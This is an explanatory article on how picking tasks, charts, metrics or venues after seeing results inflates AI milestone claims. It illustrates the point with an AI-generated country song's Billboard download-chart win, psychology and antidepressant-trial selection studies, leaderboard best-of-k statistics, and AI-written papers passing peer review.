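# How the choice of task inflates AI milestone claims, and how to check for it

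## What an AI milestone claim says and what it leaves to choice

An AI milestone claim is a public statement that an AI system has reached a notable level of ability. It usually rests on one success or one score, such as a program beating a champion, a model topping a table of test results, or a system solving a problem that had been open for decades. The success is often real, but whoever makes the claim may have picked the task or the scoring method after seeing where the system did well. Readers seldom learn how many other tasks could have supported the same claim.

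"Walk My Walk" is a country song by Breaking Rust, an act with no human singer. In the issue dated 8 November 2025, it reached number one on Country Digital Song Sales, a weekly ranking by the American music magazine Billboard, and it stayed there the following week. MusicRadar reported this under the headline *The no. 1 country song in the US right now is AI-generated* and called the news "another milestone in the onward march of the bots".

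As Axios noted in *America's most-downloaded country artist?*, the sales chart counts only paid downloads. Billboard's Hot Country Songs chart, the one the music industry cares about most, also counts streaming and radio play. Morgan Wallen's "I Got Better" led that chart in both weeks, and Luke Combs and then Chase Matthew led the radio chart.

Few people buy downloads any more, so a song can lead a download chart with few sales. Particle.news, in *AI-Made 'Walk My Walk' Holds No. 1 on Billboard's Country Digital Sales*, reported that "Walk My Walk" sold roughly 2,500 copies and attributed the figure to Luminate, the company behind Billboard's sales data. The other common figure, 3,000, comes from a Billboard bulletin of 6 October cited by The Independent in *The most downloaded country song in the US right now was made by AI* (2025), so it describes an earlier leader of the same chart.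 At 99 cents a copy, either figure comes to $3,000 or less, and The Independent pointed out that a single customer with that much to spend could have pushed the song up the ranking. Saving Country Music, in *AI Song Tops Billboard Chart*, suspects that something of the kind happened. Even if every buyer was a genuine fan, there were no more than about 2,500 of them.

An older Billboard bulletin illustrates the gap between the two charts. In one week of January 2024, the leader of Hot Country Songs drew 21.5 million streams in the United States, according to Billboard's *Country Update* (2024). "Walk My Walk" had about 2.5 million streams on Spotify in total when it first topped the download chart. The bulletin also reports that Tim McGraw's 2004 ballad "Live Like You Were Dying" returned to the download chart at number three, helped by a price of 69 cents. It had sold 3,000 copies, up 1,547%,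 which implies about 180 the week before.

Then there is the song that sat one place below the AI track. The Needle Drop, in *AI-generated country song tops Billboard chart*, identified it as Ella Langley's "Choosin' Texas". Within a month "Choosin' Texas" was leading Hot Country Songs, and by July 2026 it had spent 12 weeks at the top of the Hot 100, Billboard's main chart for all genres, as Michigan Public reported in *These three artists are poised to invade the top of the pop charts* (2026). "Walk My Walk", meanwhile, was missing from the daily country streaming charts of Spotify and Apple Music even while it led the download chart. Two neighbours on one chart had very little else in common. (A single pair of songs, picked with hindsight, is weak evidence too.)

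### The parts of a claim

Any milestone claim has seven parts, whether or not the headline mentions them.

| Part | "Walk My Walk" | What could have stood there instead |
|---|---|---|
| System: what performed | One song by Breaking Rust | Another song by the same act; another AI act; a human songwriter with an AI voice |
| Task: what it had to do | Sell to the public | Win radio play; keep listeners; impress critics |
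| Category: the field of rivals | Country songs | Gospel, R&B, rock, new artists, all songs |
| Metric: what counts as doing well | Paid downloads in a week | Streams, radio play, or a mixture |
| Threshold: the level that earns the headline | Number one | Top ten; any place at all |
| Test conditions: the rules and circumstances | 99 cents a copy, on a chart open to AI songs | Another price; a chart closed to AI songs |
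| Date: when it happened | Issues of 8 and 15 November 2025 | Any other week |

Billboard had settled its categories, metrics and weekly timetable long before Breaking Rust existed. Nobody bent the rules, but reporters were free to choose which chart to write about, and they chose once the results were in. AI developers have a similar freedom with benchmarks, the standard sets of test questions on which they compare models. A developer cannot rewrite a public benchmark, but it has dozens to choose from, as Lawrence Chan, an AI safety researcher, observed in *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* It can also choose how to put the questions to its model.

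People disputed even the system part of the claim. The Needle Drop described Breaking Rust's "Walk My Walk" as the first AI-generated song to lead any Billboard chart. But Xania Monet, a singer who exists only as an AI avatar, had already topped the R&B download chart, according to Moderelli (2025), in *AI-Generated Song Tops Country Sales Chart*. Monet has a human songwriter, Telisha Jones of Mississippi. If Monet's song counts as AI-generated, Breaking Rust was not first. If only songs made entirely by machine count, Breaking Rust may have been first, though nobody has established exactly how much of "Walk My Walk" a human made. The Week, in *The most downloaded country song in the US is AI-generated*, avoided the problem by claiming a first only for "this particular chart".

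Test conditions can produce a failure as easily as a success. In May 2026 a version of Madonna's "Like a Prayer" with AI-generated vocals and drums reached number two on Australia's chart of domestic singles. In August the Australian Recording Industry Association announced that it would bar wholly AI-generated tracks from its charts. McGuirk (2026) reported in *Australia bans AI-generated music* that a song now needs human writers and human performers on the lead vocal and primary instruments to be eligible. A claim in 2027 that no fully AI-generated song had made the Australian charts all year could therefore be true because of the rule, whatever the quality of the music.

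### Existence, rate and trend

Milestone claims come in three strengths, and much of the trouble starts when a reader takes a weak one for a strong one.

An existence claim is a claim that a system did something at least once. For example, one verified case is enough to make "An AI-generated song led a Billboard chart in November 2025" true. Such a claim can be worth making. In *Your new favorite band may be AI* (Semancik, 2025), Josh Antonuccio, who directs Ohio University's School of Media Arts and Studies, granted that a download chart is less remarkable than the Hot 100 but said that an AI number one on any Billboard chart "feels significant".

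A rate claim is about how often a system succeeds on a given kind of task. "AI can now turn out country hits" is an informal rate claim. To support it, someone has to define a hit and report how many songs the system produced and how many of them were hits.

A trend claim is about how fast ability is growing. It requires the same measurement on at least two dates, under the same conditions.

A claim that something happened once easily turns into a claim that it holds generally or is part of a trend. MusicRadar's headline dropped the words "digital song sales", which made a narrow fact look general. The phrase about an onward march then presented a single event as a trend. Readers also make these inferences themselves, because they are used to judging people. A human singer with a number one song normally has an audience, a record of earlier songs and a fair chance of another success, so readers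 infer all of that from "number one". This otherwise reasonable inference is much weaker when someone has searched for the one chart that the singer happens to lead.

A shrinking market also weakens the trend claim. Country downloads fell by 14.6% in 2021, to 23.8 million, according to Billboard's *Country Update* (2022). As buyers leave a market, the number of sales needed to lead it tends to fall, so AI songs could climb a download chart year after year without getting any better.

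The trend claim may still be true. Stereogum reported in *Treblo Appears To Confirm Fenix Flexin's "Rubberz" Is The First AI-Generated Hot 100 Hit* (2026) that an executive at the company Treblo apparently confirmed in August 2026 that AI had generated "Rubberz", by the Los Angeles rapper Fenix Flexin. That would make it the first AI-generated hit on the Hot 100, a much broader chart than the download chart. A prediction in November 2025 that AI music would reach a broader chart was therefore correct, but the download chart was thin evidence for it.

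### Choice without cheating

Psychologists ran into the same problem in their experiments. In *False-Positive Psychology* (2011), Joseph Simmons, Leif Nelson and Uri Simonsohn used the term "researcher degrees of freedom" for the choices in a study that could reasonably have gone another way and that change the result. These include how many people to test, whom to exclude and which of several outcomes to report.

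To show what such choices can do, the three ran a real experiment that reached an absurd conclusion. Students listened to either the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" or an instrumental piece, then gave their dates of birth. Those who had heard the Beatles were nearly a year and a half younger, a statistically significant difference. But the three had also played some students another song, which the first write-up left out. They had asked many questions besides age, checked the results along the way without deciding beforehand when to stop, and adjusted for the age of each student's father. Without that adjustment, the effect was not significant. Leaving out such details is selective reporting, which means publishing the favourable results of a larger set and omitting the rest, whether or not anyone intends to mislead.

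Simmons and his co-authors did this deliberately, to make a point. Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken argued in *The Garden of Forking Paths* (2013) that the same problem can arise unintentionally. A researcher who honestly runs only one analysis still has the problem if different data would have led them to a different analysis.

That describes the song fairly well. Journalists heard about "Walk My Walk" because it topped a chart, so they didn't have to search Billboard's charts for an AI act. If it had topped a different chart, they would have written a similar headline about that one. Chan similarly says that AI companies' exaggerated claims are not always deliberate, since even experts find it hard to know how well a model performs, and developers sometimes update models with little notice. It is therefore more useful for a critic to ask what else the claimant would have been glad to announce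 than to ask whether the claimant was honest.

Choosing the task is a different fault from leakage or training towards a test. Leakage occurs when test questions get into a model's training data, so that the model can repeat answers it has already seen. Training towards a test occurs when developers train a model heavily on one kind of question until its score overstates the ability the test is supposed to measure.

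### The qualifying set, the attempted set and the reference class

To ask what else would have counted, one needs names for three collections of tasks that are easy to mix up.

The qualifying set is all the tasks, categories and metrics that would have justified the same headline. Its size depends on the headline's wording. The set for "AI song tops a country chart" contains the country rankings for downloads, for radio play and for all measures combined, along with any that streaming services publish. The set for "AI song tops a Billboard chart" is far larger, because it includes the Hot 100 and what MusicRadar, in *Even Better Than The Real Thing?*, called "a small legion" of genre and specialist charts. AI acts had already appeared on some of these. Mixmag Asia reported that Monet had reached number three in gospel and that Enlly Blue, an AI-assisted act, had reached number 15 in rock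 downloads.

The attempted set is all the tasks the system was tried on, including the ones it failed. Taste of Country counted eight Breaking Rust songs on Spotify at the time, and the most streamed was "Livin' on Borrowed Time", ahead of "Walk My Walk". Those eight songs are the attempted set if the system is Breaking Rust. But most headlines described the system as "AI", which expands the set to every AI-generated song on the market, and the streaming service Deezer alone was receiving more than 50,000 of those a day.

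A song automatically competes on every chart for which it is eligible once it goes on sale, so one release amounts to many attempts at once. But an AI developer has to run its model on each benchmark, so it knows which ones it tried, even if the public doesn't.

The reference class is the stated population of tasks that a claim is about, against which a success is counted. It needs to be stated because one success among the eight songs of a single act is a respectable record, while one among all the AI country songs released that autumn would be a very poor one. The headlines about "Walk My Walk" gave no reference class, so readers supplied their own, which for many was probably something like "country music".

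Anyone judging a milestone claim has eight questions to answer. The first is how much the choice of task could have inflated the claim, because if the inflation is small, the other questions hardly matter.

1. How much could choosing after the fact have inflated the result?
2. What else would have earned the same headline?
3. How many tasks did the system attempt, and how many of those attempts failed?
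4. Do the metric, the threshold and the test conditions fit what the headline suggests?
5. Which benchmarks and which versions of the model did the developer show, and which did it keep back?
6. What does the success still show, once the reader has allowed for selection?
7. Did the claimant fix the tasks before the attempt?
8. Did the claimant report the full set of tasks along with the result?

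## How much choosing after the fact inflates a result

Suppose an AI system has a 2% chance of solving any one problem of a certain kind, and its developer tries it on 50 of them. How likely is the developer to have a success to announce? It is easiest to start with the chance of having none. The system fails on each problem with probability 0.98. If the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one has no bearing on the others, it fails on all 50 with a probability of 0.98 multiplied by itself 50 times, which is about 36%. That leaves a 64% chance of at least one success. For any number k of independent tries, each with a chance p of success:

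chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^k

| Chance on each problem | 1 problem | 10 problems | 50 problems | 700 problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0.2% | 2% | 10% | 75% |
| 2% | 2% | 18% | 64% | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 10% | 65% | 99.5% | over 99.9% |

As a rule of thumb, the chance of a headline passes one half when the number of problems tried, k, reaches about 0.7/p, where p is the system's chance of solving each problem. For the 2% system, that takes 35 problems.

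Choosing after the fact also makes a success weaker evidence of ability. If the developer names one problem beforehand and the system solves it, that success is ten times as likely with a system that solves 20% of such problems as with the 2% system, so it is good evidence of ability. If the developer instead tries 50 problems and announces whatever works, the 20% system is almost certain to produce an announcement, but the 2% system also produces one 64% of the time. The announcement is then only about 1.6 times as likely with the better system. Someone who sees only the success cannot tell which procedure the developer followed, or how strong the evidence is.

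### A trend without any improvement

A weaker system might have a 0.2% chance of solving each problem. In its first year, researchers try it on 50 problems, and the chance that it solves at least one and makes a headline is about 10%. By the second year it costs less to run and more people have access to it, so they try it on 700 problems, and that chance rises to about 75%. The system is the same and its chance on each problem is still 0.2%, but a success in the second year would naturally be reported as AI solving a kind of problem it could not solve the year before.

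Knowing the number of attempts helps, but with these figures it isn't enough to show whether the success rate rose or fell. The expected number of successes is 0.1 in the first year and 1.4 in the second, so a typical record would be none out of 50 followed by one out of 700. None in 50 is consistent with any true rate from zero to several per cent, and one in 700 with any rate from below 0.01% to about 0.8%.

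When the counts are large enough, more attempts alone would not explain why successes rose much faster than attempts. If attempts rise 14-fold and successes rise 100-fold, either the system got better, its users did, or they moved on to easier problems.

### The best of several scores

Many milestone claims rest on a test score, and the developer can pick the highest of several. Part of any score is luck, because another set of questions of the same kind would have given a slightly different result. The standard deviation measures the size of this variation. If a developer tests two equally good models, the higher score will on average be 0.56 standard deviations above their true level. This excess rises to 0.85 for three models, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred, growing more slowly with each model added.

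If a model would answer 70% of a certain type of question correctly in the long run, its score on a test of 500 such questions has a standard deviation of about two percentage points. If a developer has ten equally good models and each answers its own random set of 500 questions, the best score will be about 73%. With a hundred models it will be about 75%, so the record on a leaderboard can rise just because more models have entered. Longer tests reduce the problem. With 5,000 questions, the best of ten would score about 71%.

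Picking the best of many equally capable models raises the score by a few standard deviations at most. On a 500-question test, that cannot turn 10% into 60%, however many models the developer tried in private.

Smith and Winkler's *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006) describes the same effect in business decisions, where a manager estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate. Their simplest case has three options of equal value, which gives the 0.85 above. If each option is instead one standard deviation better than the next, the winner's estimate is still 0.54 standard deviations too high on average, according to their 2007 correction. The original article gave 0.22 because of an error in the simulation. At that separation the manager picks the best option 73% of the time, so the choice is usually right even though the estimate is inflated. Similarly, a leaderboard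 can rank the right model first and still exaggerate its lead.

The overstatement nearly vanishes when the options are far apart, falling to 0.07 when neighbours are three standard deviations apart. Selection therefore matters most when the options are close together, as they often are near the top of a leaderboard.

So far each score has had its own independent luck. Versions of one model usually answer the same questions, however, and they tend to get the same ones wrong. If the test happens to suit one version, it probably suits them all, and the developer gains nothing from that shared luck by choosing among them. To see how much this matters, split the luck in each score into a part that all versions share and a part that belongs to one version. If the correlation between scores is ρ, the shared part makes up a fraction ρ of the variance (the square of the standard deviation), and the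 separate part makes up the remaining 1 − ρ. Choosing the best version exploits only the separate part, whose standard deviation is √(1 − ρ) times that of the whole. The expected excess shrinks by the same factor:

expected excess of the best score = (excess for k independent scores) × √(1 − ρ)

For ten versions, the excess is 1.54 standard deviations when ρ is 0, 1.09 when ρ is 0.5, and 0.49 when ρ is 0.9. Ten identical versions give no excess.

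Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, measured the correlation ρ in 12 families of closely related public language models. The family averages ranged from 0.66 to 0.86, with a median of 0.71. At the median, the inflation is a little over half of what it would be for independent scores. In their illustration, a leaderboard would need the same margin to guard against a lucky result among 27 related versions as among 5 to 19 independent ones, depending on ρ.

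The correlation is easy to measure wrongly, too. Yang and Chen looked at five versions of a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on two tests: MMLU, which has about 14,000 questions on many subjects, and GSM8K, which has about 1,300 mathematical word problems. Across all the questions together, the versions had a correlation of about 0.9, which would leave less than a third of the inflation. But a leaderboard that averages the two test scores gives the tests equal weight, and the shorter test is much noisier. It supplied 91% of the luck in the average, and the versions agreed less on it. The correlation between the average scores was only 0.46, which leaves nearly three quarters of the inflation. It rose again, to 0.92, when they treated whole MMLU subjects as the unit of luck in place of single questions. So "these models are nearly identical" is a weaker defence than it sounds, at least until someone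 says which correlation they mean. (The number of versions is often secret as well, and Yang and Chen's main purpose was to find out how many a given claim could survive.)

### How a few choices multiply

A developer usually chooses more than the task, and the options at each choice multiply. Suppose a company would be happy to announce that its model leads the field in mathematics, programming, law or medicine. In each category, it could report the share of correct answers, the rank among rival models or the gain over its previous model. It could also run the test without tools, with a search engine or with extra time to reason. Four categories, three metrics and three test conditions give 4 × 3 × 3 = 36 ways to reach much the same headline.

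If each route had a 2% chance of working and all were independent, the chance of at least one headline would be 52%. But the routes are correlated, since a model that leads in law by one metric will probably lead by another. In the extreme case where all nine routes within a category succeed or fail together, the company would have only four independent chances, and the probability of a headline would be 8%. The true probability lies somewhere between 8% and 52%. Counting routes gives an upper limit on the inflation, and a closer estimate requires some idea of how strongly the routes are correlated.

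### What psychologists and doctors measured

In one example from psychology, both the choices and the correlations are known. For *False-Positive Psychology* (2011), Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn simulated studies in which there was no effect to find, because the participants differed only at random. Psychologists conventionally call a result significant if chance alone would produce one at least as strong no more than 5% of the time. A researcher with a single planned analysis should therefore get a false positive in 5% of such studies. Simmons and colleagues generated 15,000 samples for each situation and counted how often a researcher with some room for choice would find at least one significant result.

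| What the simulated researcher could choose | Share of studies with a false positive |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 5% |
| Either of two related outcomes, or their average | 9.5% |
| Whether to add 10 people per group to the first 20 after seeing the result | 7.7% |
| Whether and how to take gender into account | 11.7% |
| Which of three experimental conditions to compare | 12.6% |
| The first three of these freedoms together | 30.9% |
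| All four together | 60.7% |

The worst of the four freedoms alone gives a false positive in about one study in eight, but all four together make a false positive more likely than not.

Correlated tests produce a false positive less often than the same number of independent tests. The researcher with two outcomes runs three tests, one on each outcome and one on their average. Three independent tests would give a false positive 14% of the time, but these gave one 9.5% of the time, slightly less often than two independent tests would. Simmons and colleagues set the correlation between the outcomes at 0.5, and they note that a lower correlation would produce more false positives. The effect is similar when the researcher uses all four freedoms. If every option can be combined with every other, there are 3 × 2 × 3 × 4 = 72 ways to analyse the study. Seventy-two independent tests would give a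 false positive 97.5% of the time, but the rate in the simulation was 60.7%, about the same as for 18 independent tests.

Repeated checking greatly raises the false positive rate, even when the researcher doesn't choose among outcomes. A researcher who starts with 10 people per group, tests for significance each time one more person is added to each group, and stops at the first significant result or at 50 per group will get a false positive 22% of the time. Developers who keep testing versions of a model until one passes some mark run a similar risk.

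Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2018) recalled that many researchers, themselves included, had admitted to leaving out measures or participants to reach significance. Everyone had thought this was wrong the way jaywalking is wrong, but the simulations persuaded them that it was wrong "the way it is wrong to rob a bank".

The 60.7% comes from simulating a researcher who studies an effect that does not exist and uses all four freedoms. The share of published findings that are false also depends on how many researchers behave like that and how often they study real effects, and a simulation cannot supply either number. The 60.7% is therefore not the share of psychology that is false. Replication Index's *Estimating the False Discovery Risk of Psychology Science* (2022) observed that many later articles cited the simulation paper as a sign that false positives were common in the published literature.

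Measuring this inflation on real results requires a field where somebody kept all of them, such as medicine. Drug companies that want approval in the United States must register their trials with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), state in advance how they will judge success and later hand over the results. For *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008) obtained the FDA's reviews of 12 antidepressants, which covered 74 trials with 12,564 patients. They then searched the medical journals for each trial and wrote to the manufacturers about any they could not find.

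A doctor who read only the journals would have found 51 of these 74 trials, 48 of them (94%) apparently successful. The FDA judged that 38 of the 74 (51%) had succeeded, and journals published 37 of those. Of the other 36, which the FDA considered negative or questionable, journals never published 22, published 11 in a form that made them look successful, and published three as unsuccessful.

The 11 articles most resemble a milestone claim with a convenient metric. In each, the planned measure of success had shown no significant benefit, and the article replaced it with a different result that was favourable. Two of the articles still mentioned the planned result further down, and the other nine left it out.

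Selection also made the drugs look stronger. The advantage over placebo was 0.31 standard deviations in the FDA's data and 0.41 in the journals, an increase of 32%. For individual drugs, the increase ranged from 11% to 69%. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) later found a smaller gap for newer drugs.

Turner and colleagues could not tell whether companies had held trials back or journals had turned them down. They excluded articles that combined several trials, so they probably counted a few published trials as unpublished. When they pooled all the trials of each drug, every one of the 12 drugs beat placebo, so selection had exaggerated a real benefit.

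The 32% is also a poor guide to the size of the problem in AI, and probably too low. It is an average over all the published trials, so results that would have been published anyway dilute the effect of selection. A milestone claim usually rests on the claimant's single best result, so the effect isn't diluted.

### Luck and ease

Bell and Kampman (2021), in *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis*, thought that many of these findings carry over to AI. They warned that researchers may test various ideas against a benchmark and publish the most promising, or settle on a metric or dataset once they know the results, and that this invalidates any statistical test. They are right about the test, but statistical tests guard against luck, and milestone claims are often misleading for other reasons.

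In the psychology simulations, there was no real effect, so every positive result was luck. A researcher who found an effect and ran the same analysis on new participants would find it again only 5% of the time. This is chance selection, which means picking a result that was partly luck, so that it shrinks when someone repeats the test. The antidepressant trials were a milder case, because the drugs had a real effect but trials with luckier results were more likely to be published.

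Suppose a system always solves the same five tasks out of 100 and never solves the rest. Its developer tries all 100 and announces one of the five. A sceptic asks for repeats, and the system solves that task 20 more times in a row. If the system had only a 5% chance on each run, such a streak would come up about once in 10^26 attempts, so the success was no fluke. But the repeats are no evidence about the 95 tasks the system fails, because they test only the announced one. This is difficulty selection, which means picking a task that really is easier for the system than the rest, so that the success repeats but does not extend to other tasks.

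Compare this system with one that has a 5% chance on every task, every time.

| What the tester does | A system with a 5% chance on every task | A system that always solves the same 5 tasks out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Tries all 100 tasks once | About 5 successes | 5 successes |
| Repeats a task that the system has solved | 5% chance of success | Certain success |
| Draws one of the 100 tasks at random | 5% chance of success | 5% chance of success |

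After a single pass through the tasks, the two developers could publish the same announcement. Repeating the announced task distinguishes the systems, but overstates the ability of the narrower one. Only drawing a task at random gives the figure that a reader of the headline wants, which is 5% for both systems.

"Walk My Walk" had a second week at number one, which made a one-week fluke less likely. But this was a repeat on the same chart, so it could not show whether the song would do well on a harder one.

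Repeating a test is still a good way to check whether a selected result was due to chance. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), which sets out standards for experiments on people who use AI, cites evidence that only about half of published claims in the social and behavioural sciences hold up with new data. Luck is not the only reason for such failures, but researchers would not know about them without repeating the studies. But a successful repeat is misleading when a developer offers it as proof of a general ability.

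Which kind of selection matters more depends on the claim. A narrow lead on a short test, picked from many versions of a model, may be mostly luck. But once a computer has checked a mathematical proof, the theorem is proved, no matter how many other problems the system failed on or how lucky the successful run was. If someone goes on to claim that the system can solve open problems in general, the main question is how easy that particular problem was.

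Most scores reflect both ease and luck. Suppose a developer tests a model on ten subjects and reports the best score. The model's true level varies between subjects with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, because some subjects are easier for it, and luck adds a standard deviation of 5. Variances add, so the total variance is 100 + 25 = 125, which gives a standard deviation of about 11 points. If the variation follows a bell curve, the best of ten scores will be about 17 points above the model's average, on average. Ease accounts for four fifths of the variance (100 out of 125) and, on average, four fifths of the excess. A repeat on the same subject will therefore lower the score by only about 3 points, and the developer can honestly say that the result held up, but a test on a new subject drawn at random will, on average, remove all 17 points.

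*Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting* (2024) comes close to measuring this inflation. Roque, Soares and colleagues ran 13 methods for predicting series such as sales or traffic on 13 standard datasets. Articles that introduce a new method typically report three to six datasets, so the team tested how good each method could look if its inventor chose the most flattering ones. With four datasets, 46% of the methods (six) could come out best, and 77% (ten) could make the top three. With three datasets, all but one of the methods could make the top three, and even with six, 77% could.

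Part of the reason is that there are 715 ways to choose four datasets out of 13. The methods also have different strengths. Informer and TCN, two neural network methods, ranked anywhere from first to last depending on the dataset, while the rank of ETS, a much older statistical method, varied less. Much of this variation is presumably real, because a method that assumes a regular seasonal pattern will do well on data that has one. If so, a rival who reran Informer on its four best datasets would largely confirm its lead. Roque and colleagues found that going from three datasets to six cut the risk of naming the wrong method as best by about 40%.

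*The UCR Time Series Archive* (2018), which describes a large public collection of datasets for classifying time series, tests a deliberately silly "method" that discards the first quarter of every series and compares the rest in the ordinary way. On 20 datasets, the method beat the ordinary comparison every time. The paper then says that these 20 were hand-picked and that the method performs poorly on the full archive, as one would expect. It points out that an outsider who sees only the 20 has essentially no way of knowing whether they were chosen fairly.

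The system with five tasks may seem contrived, because real abilities come in clusters. A system that can solve one hard equation can usually solve others like it, so a single success is some evidence of a broader ability. But it doesn't show how far that ability extends. The system might be able to solve all equations or only a handful that share a hidden shortcut. Finding out requires testing it on new equations, because even a thousand more runs on the original one wouldn't distinguish between these possibilities.

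A few randomly drawn tasks can be enough to test a claim. Suppose a headline leads people to think that a system solves at least half of the tasks of some kind. If the system fails all ten tasks in a random draw, that is strong evidence against the belief, because a system that good would fail all ten less than once in a thousand times. Ruling out lower success rates takes a larger draw. Thirty failures in a row put the success rate below about 10%, with 95% confidence. The system that solves five tasks out of 100 would probably fail all ten tasks in a random draw, even though it passes every repeat of its celebrated task.

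The new tasks have to be drawn at random from all the tasks the claim covers. If the developer picks them because they resemble the old one, the system may pass them all, since they will be easy for the same reason the first one was.

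## Listing everything that would have earned the same headline

How far choice can inflate a result depends on how many routes led to the headline and how easy the easiest of them were. An outsider can estimate both, without any help from the developer, in four steps:

1. Write the headline in general words, leaving out details that only the actual winner could supply.
2. List every task, venue or category that would have satisfied it. This is the qualifying set.
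3. Put the list in order of difficulty.
4. Mark where the actual success lies.

The wording in step 1 can easily be too narrow. Adding the name of the chart and the week to "AI song tops a country chart" would cut the list to one entry, but nobody had been waiting for an AI to lead Country Digital Song Sales that week. A fair test for including another entry is whether a newspaper would have run much the same story about it.

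The order in step 3 should come from how well people do at each task, or from some other measure independent of the AI result. Otherwise a critic can always decide that whatever the machine has just done was the easy task. In *Toward Better AI Milestones*, Steve Newman (2023) describes a cycle in which someone proposes a test that seems to require intelligence, a program passes it, and everyone then agrees that the test never required intelligence. Ordering by human results doesn't fully prevent this, since some tasks that people find hard, such as chess, turned out to suit machines.

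### "AI writes a peer-reviewed paper"

In March 2025 Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, announced that a paper by its system The AI Scientist-v2 had passed peer review. People gave the system a broad topic, and it proposed a hypothesis, wrote and ran the code, drew the figures and wrote the text.

According to Sakana AI's *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025), the team submitted three papers to "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", a workshop on the limitations of deep learning at ICLR, one of the three leading machine learning conferences. The reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions might be AI-generated, but not which ones. One paper scored 6, 7 and 6 out of 10, above the average threshold for acceptance. The other two fell short, one with scores of 3, 7 and 4 and the other with 3, 3 and 3, according to Sakana AI's *AI Scientist ICLR2025 Workshop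 Experiment*.

The organisers never formally accepted the successful paper. They skipped their final review because the team had agreed beforehand to withdraw any AI-generated paper that got through. Sakana AI acknowledged that the organisers could in theory have rejected it, but *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that they would in all likelihood have accepted it.

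Stated generally, the headline is "AI writes a peer-reviewed paper". It would cover a four-page note or a full-length article, in any field, at a workshop, a main conference or a journal, whether a machine did everything or people tidied up afterwards. The list is long, since the big machine learning conferences alone host dozens of workshops a year. Workshops are among the easier options. Lu and colleagues give an acceptance rate of 70% for this workshop and 32% for the main ICLR conference that year.

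At a venue that accepts 70% of submissions, a team with three papers of ordinary quality would get at least one accepted 97% of the time. If each paper had only half the usual chance, 35%, the team would still succeed 73% of the time. An ordinary team could expect about two acceptances out of three, so one is below average, but three papers are too few to show a real difference. An ordinary team would get one or none accepted 22% of the time.

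Lu and colleagues say they submitted only to this workshop, so Sakana AI chose the venue before it knew the result. The venue was still an easy one, and its theme also helped. The workshop encourages papers on methods that didn't work, which is what the successful paper reported. Sakana AI defends the choice by saying that science needs a place to publish negative results. That is true, but a system whose ideas often fail also has a better chance at a workshop that welcomes such results.

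People also selected the papers. *The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025) explains that the system produced about 40 ideas, from which the team picked three, ran each several times and submitted the best manuscript from each. The team plainly presented the result as an existence claim, that the system could get at least one paper through review, and left its success rate for future work. The team's own reviewers thought the successful paper was good enough for a workshop, but that none of the three was good enough for the main conference. They also found an overlap of about 57% between the training and test data for the model in the successful paper.

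Even the claim to be "first" depends on the wording. R&D World (2025) added an editor's note to its story saying that a rival, the Autoscience Institute, claimed that papers by its agent Carl had been accepted earlier. In a footnote, Sakana AI discussed another group, whose partly AI-written papers were accepted to a "tiny papers" track at the same conference. Sakana AI objected that people had written or edited parts of those papers and that the reviewers had, on average, recommended rejection. Both objections are reasonable, but they also show that the easiest entry on the list is acceptance to a track with a lower bar than the workshop.

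The same year, the company Intology announced that its system Zochi had achieved a harder entry on the list, a paper in the main programme of ACL, the leading conference on language processing. ACL (2025) received more than 8,300 submissions and accepted 1,700 for the main programme, about 20%. It accepted another 1,392 for Findings, a companion volume, which brings the acceptance rate to 37%. An AI paper in Findings would probably have made news as well. According to the announcement, reposted as *zochi publishes a paper*, Intology submitted only this one paper. People made the figures, formatted the citations, fixed small errors and wrote the replies to the reviewers.

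| Route to the headline, easiest first | Acceptance rate | AI result in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| "Tiny papers" track at ICLR | Not published, but the bar was deliberately low | Partly AI-written papers accepted |
| Workshop at ICLR | 70% | **The AI Scientist: one paper out of three above the threshold** |
| Main conference, ICLR | 32% | Sakana AI's team judged its three papers too weak |
| Main conference, ACL | About 20% | Zochi's paper accepted, with human help |

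The AI Scientist's place in the table correctly showed how little its success implied about main conferences in March 2025, but it didn't indicate how soon AI systems would succeed there.

Acceptance rates can mislead as a measure of difficulty. Agents4Science, an online conference held in October 2025, asked for papers with an AI as first author. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (2025) reports that the conference accepted 48 of 253 complete submissions, or 19%. That rate is slightly lower than ACL's, but the papers were competing against other AI-led papers, and AI reviewers did the first round of scoring. Most of the accepted papers also had human help. *The Denario project* (2025), which describes a system that had a paper accepted, reports that only five of the 48 were fully AI-generated.

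A paper can also be called "peer-reviewed" when only one person has reviewed it. In *FARS*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2026) had an automated system write 166 papers and recruited volunteers to review them on ICLR's scale, where 6 is the threshold for acceptance. Of the 140 papers that got a review, 16 (11.4%) averaged 6. Fourteen of those had a single reviewer, and the other two were among the 95 papers with two or three reviewers. One of Sakana AI's rejected papers got a 7 from one reviewer, so it would also have passed if that reviewer had been the only one.

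The reviewer may not be a person at all. Pfister (2026), in *ScientistTwo*, reports that the system's papers got higher average ratings than human-written ones, from AI reviewers. How much that means depends on the reviewer. The one that Lu and colleagues built was about as accurate as human reviewers overall, but on papers from 2025 it wanted to accept 52% of those that the conference had rejected. A different automated reviewer, used in *ScientistOne* (2026), turned down all 15 of the papers it saw from The AI Scientist-v2. (*ScientistOne* presents a competing system, which got six out of 15 accepted.)

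The list keeps growing, mostly with entries of easy or medium difficulty. A workshop at NeurIPS 2026 had a track for AI-led papers, and its organisers pointed to a new conference where AI agents do all the reviewing. At ALIFE 2026, a conference on artificial life, a paper made with an AI system earned a main conference talk, though *The Agentic Scientist* (2026) says that people verified and edited the paper and used the system as a tool. More AI papers will pass peer review each year simply because more venues invite them.

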